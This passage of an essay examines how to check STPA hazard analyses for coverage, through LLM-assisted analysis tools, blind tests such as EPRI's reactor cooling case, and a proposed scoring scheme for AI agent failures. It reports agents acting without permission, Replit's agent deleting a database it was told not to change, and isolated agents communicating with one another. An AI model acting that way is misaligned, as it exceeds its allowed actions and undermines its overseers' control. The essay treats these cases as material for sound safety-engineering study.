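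The defence works for judgements that the analyst recorded. Suppose the provider's file states that a refund one day late is not hazardous. An auditor can find the entry, ask why, and point to customers who would miss a rent payment. Carlucci and colleagues list the public sources behind their assumptions and state that they focus on two of their six losses, so a reader who thinks another loss matters more can challenge that choice.

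An analyst's omission may leave nothing in the file for an auditor to check, as with the train door table that lacked an "emergency" variable. If the analyst never considered whether somebody had just changed the customer's bank details, the file contains no judgement about it. An auditor who notices the gap is using knowledge from outside the file and is in effect acting as a second analyst.

Auditability still makes disagreements easier to resolve once somebody has found them. If one analyst treats the customer as a controller and another doesn't, they can compare their diagrams and see what each choice adds. With two unstructured lists of worries, they might not notice that they had drawn the boundary differently. But this benefit depends on having a second analysis.

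An auditor could make a small independent comparison without repeating the whole STPA. The provider might give the auditor the system documents and ask for an analysis of five randomly chosen control actions before revealing its own results. The overlap between the two analyses would give a rough estimate of what the original team had missed for those control actions. The auditor would also need to draw a control structure from scratch, because a sample from the provider's list can't reveal a control action that isn't on it.

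### Language models as analysts

Language models could make second and third analyses much less work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, people still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. They give these to OpenAI's GPT-4o, including a picture of the control structure, and the model drafts up to 50 unsafe control actions or loss scenarios per prompt. An engineer rejects the wrong ones and adds others.

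The framework's developers tested it on an example from the STPA handbook and report high accuracy. They cite less encouraging earlier results, including work by Diemert and Weber in which fewer than half of a language model's outputs were correct. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer errors.

Accuracy in this test measures how many of the model's entries an engineer accepts as valid, but not how many hazards the model missed. Acceptance is also a judgement, and another engineer might accept different entries. The handbook has been public since 2018, so the model's training data may include the example or discussions of it. Most importantly, the model works from a control structure that people drew, including any gaps they left in it.

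*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that gives a language model more of the work. The model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. For each command in that structure, software then creates four empty slots, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The provider's original diagram has ten commands if we count approval and rejection as one, so the tool would create 40 slots. It would create the same 40 even if phone staff could also issue refunds, because it creates slots only for the commands in the diagram.

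Eight automated checks then look for problems such as vague wording, overconfidence, unverified references to standards, and missing links between entries. If they find an error, engineers can still read the draft, but the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason. The checks help catch careless work, but a well-written analysis with a missing controller could pass all eight.

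The tool can also compare analyses by two models, which its developers call voting. An early version compared labels and reported 100 per cent disagreement when the models used different names for the same controllers. The current version compares the words in two entries, ignoring common ones such as "the". It divides the number of words the entries share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and counts them as a match if the result is at least 0.4.

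Suppose one model writes "agent refunds router twice" and another writes "agent pays duplicate router refund". These mean the same thing, but they share only "agent" and "router" out of seven different words. The tool would score the match at 2/7, or about 0.29, and count them as different unsafe control actions. When the developers compared meanings with a separate language-processing model, they found match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher, which they treat as an upper bound. The capture-recapture formula could therefore give very different estimates from the same two analyses, depending on how the actions were matched.

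The developers report that the tool's process was stable under fixed settings with models from five companies, and that it produced 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Fixed settings make an analysis easier to reproduce, which helps an auditor. They also helped the developers find a mistake. An earlier run had seemed to show the tool covering all the principles they were looking for, but that result disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions.

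This kind of repeatability does not independently confirm the results. If a model produces the same 40 entries twice because its settings are fixed, the formula gives 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, which suggests that nothing is missing. Changing the random seed, a number that affects which words the model selects, allows the results to vary, but every run still uses the same model.

Suppose again that there are 100 unsafe actions, and that the model lacks the knowledge to recognise 30 of them. It has a 60 per cent chance of finding each of the other 70 in any one run. After *k* independent runs, the expected number found is

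70 × (1 − 0.4ᵏ)

This gives 42 unsafe actions after one run, about 59 after two, 66 after three and 69 after five. The extra runs are worthwhile because they find 27 more. But new entries then almost stop appearing, and the team may conclude that the list is complete when 30 unsafe actions are still missing.

Using different models could help if they have different blind spots. In the tool's analysis of its own design, the stronger pair of models did better than the weaker pair, but this is little evidence that independence helps, because both stronger models were versions of Anthropic's Claude and may share training data and methods. Models from different companies may also have learned from many of the same public texts, including the handbook.

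A person who knows the provider's business is likely to have more independent knowledge. For example, the phone staff know about the older billing program even if no public text mentions it. The provider should ask them what could go wrong before showing them the model's list, so that the list doesn't influence their answers.

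## Checking STPA against failures that happened

Real failures are a better test of coverage than a second analyst's opinion, because both analysts can overlook a hazard that later causes a failure. The fairest test is to finish an analysis, leave it unchanged, and later check whether it includes the failures that the system has had. Such a test could check the *STPA Handbook*'s claim that analysts can identify early the "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only in operation.

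Leveson lists three ways to evaluate a hazard analysis method:

- Compare its results with what happens when the system enters service.
- Collect past accidents and ask which of their causes the method finds, or could have found.
- Apply several methods to one system and compare the causes they identify.

The second way of checking STPA is much too easy to pass. Suppose a customer is injured after following the support agent's advice to open a plugged-in router. Anyone can then add that advice to the table of unsafe control actions, which has a column for any unsafe command. Adding it after the injury shows only that STPA can express the failure.

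A quicker test than waiting for new failures is to choose a past failure, hide it from the analysts, and see whether they find it.

### A hidden failure in a reactor's cooling system

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, ran a test of this kind. Bruce Geddes, an engineer on the project, described it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). It concerned an emergency system in which a steam turbine drives a pump that sends water into the reactor. When operators at one plant started the system for a routine test, it shut itself off, and it did so again each time they tried:

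1. A closed steam valve was leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute. The control room displayed the flow of water but not the turbine's speed.
2. The operators gave the start command, and the steam valve began to open.
3. The control software recognised the command only once a switch showed that the valve was 17 per cent open.
4. The turbine, with its head start, reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before that. The software treated this as a turbine running without a command and closed a second valve, called the governor valve, to protect it.

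Geddes gave a diagram of the system to Thomas and another MIT researcher, Blandine Antoine, but didn't tell them about the failure. Three days later they sent back a list of things that could make the system misbehave. It included the cause the plant had identified, a start signal that reached the software too late. The plant had fixed the problem by bypassing the switch.

This is better evidence than most of the trials of STPA, because somebody else held the answer and the analysts did not know it. But it was a single failure. If a method finds all *n* of *n* hidden failures, the lower 95 per cent limit on its true success rate is

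0.05^(1/n)

For one failure, the limit is 5 per cent. Ten successes out of ten would raise it to 74 per cent, and 30 out of 30 would raise it to 90 per cent.

The match is also only partial. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) lists the late signal as a possible cause of a different unsafe control action, in which the software opens the governor valve further when the turbine is already too fast. At the plant, the software closed that valve when the operators wanted water. The causes on the slide don't include a leaking steam valve or a turbine that is already turning. Geddes could still reasonably count this as a success, because an engineer who read the entry would have looked at the switch. A stricter judge might have required the rest of the explanation, since the analysts had found only one part of it.

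Geddes told the analysts to stop once they had found the cause. He mentions that their list was longer, but not how long or how many of its entries were impossible. These numbers matter because a long enough list will contain the cause of almost any failure. EPRI also fully analysed only one of the four control actions in its diagram.

John Stetkar, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's committee, called STPA "nothing more than a truth table". He pointed out that a person still has to judge every row and will lose interest long before the end of a large table. He also said that the system in the test was simple and that designers of diesel generators had been bypassing this kind of protective shutdown for 50 years. If so, an experienced engineer might have found the fault from the same diagram without STPA, but the test had no such engineer for comparison.

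*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes EPRI's work as a blind study of multiple methods, but the only blind test Geddes described to the committee used STPA. He also said that fault trees and a component-by-component failure analysis would not have revealed the problem, a claim that is weaker if nobody tried those methods blind. EPRI's own advice was more cautious. Its guideline covered six methods, and Dave Blanchard, who also presented for EPRI, doubted that any one of them could be both complete enough and affordable. He recommended combining them.

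### A collision that the analyst knew about

Leveson's own comparison used the third approach because she lacked the information for the other two. She applied STPA to the collision-avoidance system TCAS and compared the results with a fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had built for the US aviation regulator. The tree has nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near collision in mid-air. Using an expert's tree was sensible, because a researcher who builds both analyses can easily put less effort into the rival method's.

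Leveson reports that STPA identified more unsafe commands and explained them more fully. One branch of the tree ends where a pilot fails to avoid a collision because of information on the cockpit display, which the tree labels a human-factors problem. In STPA, the analyst also asks what information was missing or misleading, and why. Another branch ends at a message that the designers had removed from TCAS several years before certification. They had replaced it with a *reversal*, in which TCAS changes its instruction to one aircraft because the other hasn't followed its instruction. The tree doesn't cover why a reversal might fail to appear.

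The comparison also covers the Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction instead of the opposite one from TCAS. The STPA includes this conflict, which is missing from MITRE's tree. Leveson warns against giving this difference too much weight, because she knew about the accident and that may have influenced her analysis.

Leveson is right to be cautious, and the comparison is even more lopsided than she suggests. The fault tree was finished before the aircraft collided, so the collision was a fair test of it, and it failed. STPA was never tested this way. Her better argument is that STPA requires the analyst to consider two controllers giving conflicting commands, while a fault tree depends on the analyst thinking of the conflict. That is a good reason to expect STPA to do better next time. But such prompts can also reflect hindsight, because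 the people who write them have read about past accidents, and a prompt added after an accident will naturally find that accident.

Correctly predicting the hazard might not have saved the aircraft. The designers of TCAS knew that air traffic controllers would not see its instructions to pilots and that this might cause problems, but they accepted the risk for technical reasons. A test of coverage should count such a hazard as found and record separately that nobody acted on it.

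### Google's incidents

People often cite Google's experience as evidence that STPA anticipates real failures. Mylius summarises a 2021 account by Tim Falzone, a Google engineer, and Thomas. In the pilot it describes, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a Google service. Falzone and Thomas judged that an analysis done at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

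The four matches would be impressive if the engineers listed the defects before opening the incident records, but they could be hindsight if the engineers had read the records first. Mylius's summary doesn't specify the order. It also omits the service's total number of major incidents, so the four could be most of them or a small fraction. Describing the incidents as "prevented" assumes that Google would have repaired each defect in time.

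*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes one failure in more detail. Google limits the computing resources each internal service may use. A program called the quota rightsizer checks how much each service uses and lowers the limit if a service consistently uses less than its limit. The unsafe control action is to lower the limit below what the service needs.

Of the possible causes, one stood out: the rightsizer's usage figures, which came from several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic, could be too low. The program would then work as designed and cut the service's limit below what it needed. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the rule for adjusting limits, but they understood the figures behind it less well.

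In 2021, the rightsizer received a figure that was too low for a critical service and calculated a new limit far below the service's needs. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone that the change was pending. When the delay ended, the new limit took effect and caused a significant outage.

The explanation is convincing, but the article doesn't say whether the analysis was done before the outage, so the analysis can't count as a prediction. The case also shows why scoring needs precise rules. An analysis that listed the low usage figure but not the missing notice would have identified the start of the problem but not the last chance to stop it.

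Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems and reduced the risks before they led to outages, and that each analysis took engineer-weeks of work. Companies should use STPA this way, but nobody can observe the outages that the repairs prevented, so those outages can't be used to check STPA.

### A scoring scheme for AI agents

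No published study appears to have scored a finished STPA against later failures of an LLM agent. Such a study would need rules for deciding whether an analysis had anticipated a failure. Here is one possible set, with examples from the internet provider:

| Score | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Acting on an entry would have stopped the failure | The agent pays twice because the account record is out of date |
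| Too vague | An entry covers the failure but suggests no particular fix | The agent sends a customer the wrong message |
| Missed: hazard | The harm fits none of the listed hazards | A customer is injured |
| Missed: controller | Whoever acted is not in the control structure | Phone staff issue a refund |
| Missed: action | The controller is there, but the command is not | The agent changes a customer's bank details |
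| Missed: context | The command is there, but nobody considered the condition | The agent issues a refund just after somebody has changed the bank details |
| Missed: link | Two parts affect each other by a route that nobody drew | The agent and the monitor misread a message because they use the same model |

If several things are missing, the scorer records the one nearest the top of the table. For example, adding a "delete records" command to the diagram wouldn't help an analyst who hasn't listed a hazard that deletion could lead to. The scorer needs another score for a case the analyst considered but wrongly judged safe.

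Three failures from 2025 illustrate the scheme. In February, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking him. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing without permission. The same month, Google's Gemini command-line tool lost a user's files. It had tried to create a folder and failed, but it moved the files as if the folder existed, and they overwrote one another.

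Nobody seems to have published an STPA of these products before they failed. The table therefore transfers each failure to the internet provider and scores it against the provider's original analysis, which had three hazards and five controllers. The scores are only illustrative:

| Recorded failure | Equivalent at the provider | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs without asking | The agent pays a $400 refund that the customer is not due, before the reviewer has approved it | Missed: context. The refund row covers paying before a router comes back, but not paying before approval |
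| Replit's agent deletes a database | The agent deletes customers' records after the manager has told it to change nothing | Missed: hazard. None of the three concerns lost data |
| Gemini acts on a command that failed | The agent fails to save a record of a refund, doesn't notice, and later pays again | Listed. The proposed fix was that refunds must be in one shared record before the agent can pay |

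METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another. Any analysis that drew these agents as separate would count as missing a link between them.

Other scorers could reasonably disagree with the table. The Replit case could instead be scored as a missing action, because deleted records might delay refunds that customers are due, which is hazard H-2. The third case is scored as "listed" only because the fix would have worked. The cause in the provider's file was an older billing program that updates the record at night, not a failed save. The choice of equivalents also affects the result. If the equivalent of Operator's purchase were an agent moving a customer to a more expensive plan, the provider's analysis would have no hazard for it.

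The analysis of a coding agent by Carlucci and colleagues matches the Replit failure more closely. Their entry for an agent that ignores an order to stop covers only writing code, but deleting a database requires running a command. Unless another entry covers the deletion, the failure would be scored as a missing context, even though the analysis appeared a year later. That score is debatable, because an engineer might well have thought of the fix from the entry about writing code.

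Lists of general failure types are less useful for this kind of scoring. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of teams of LLM agents into 14 types. Four of them would score as follows against the provider's analysis:

| Failure type | Equivalent at the provider | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a step | The agent refunds the same router twice | Listed |
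| Withholding information | The agent's summary leaves out an earlier refund, and the reviewer approves another | Listed, because the reviewer relies on that summary |
| Not asking for clarification | A customer disputes one of two charges, and the agent guesses which | Missed: context |
| Drifting away from the task | The agent sends a message that has nothing to do with the case | Too vague |

Two of the four types are listed, but that is weak evidence of coverage. "Repeating a step" describes thousands of possible events, and finding any one of them in the provider's file was enough to count the type as listed. The types also describe tasks that go wrong, whether or not anyone is harmed. They would be more useful in step four, as prompts for finding causes.

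### A study that STPA could fail

A proper study would start with companies that are about to deploy an agent. At each company, one team would do an STPA, and a similar team would spend the same number of hours on an ordinary risk workshop. Both would give their results to an outsider before the launch. The outsider would rewrite the entries in one style, because scorers could easily recognise STPA's table of unsafe control actions. A year later, two scorers would compare the lists with every failure in the company's records, without knowing which method had produced which list.

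Counting only serious losses would leave too few cases to measure coverage precisely. Suppose an agent has 12 failures in a year and the STPA had listed eight of them. Coverage is then 67 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 39 to 86 per cent. Scorers could get more data by also counting hazardous states that somebody corrects before they cause damage. In Google's outage, for example, the wrong limit was pending for weeks before it did any damage.

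Repairs would also distort the results, because the more of the listed failures a company fixes before launch, the lower its STPA will score. Suppose an agent would fail in 20 ways if nothing were fixed. The STPA lists 15 of them, and the company fixes 12 of those before launch. The other three still happen, along with the five that the analysis missed. Scorers would find that the STPA had listed three of the eight failures that happened, or 38 per cent, although it had found 15 of the original 20, or 75 per cent.

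Researchers could avoid this by repeating EPRI's test on a larger scale. They would give analysts the pre-launch documents for an old version of an agent and withhold the record of what went wrong. The repairs could then no longer hide the successes. The analysts must not have heard about the failures, which rules out famous ones like the deleted database. If a language model helps with the analysis, researchers must also exclude all published failures, because the model may have been trained on reports of them.

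Counting false alarms is harder, because an entry on the STPA list can be correct even if the failure never happens. STPA assumes the worst conditions, which may not occur for years. Engineers could pick 50 entries at random and try to reproduce each one in a test copy of the system. If ten are impossible, the false alarm rate is about 20 per cent. The study should also report how many hours people spent reviewing the list.

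Vague entries need a separate check, because they can match almost anything. The scorers could compare each company's list with the failures of a different company's agent. Suppose the provider's STPA had listed eight of its own agent's 12 failures. If the same list also matched seven of 12 failures at an airline, most of its matches would come from warnings that apply to any support agent. If it matched only one, the analysts had probably found hazards specific to the provider.
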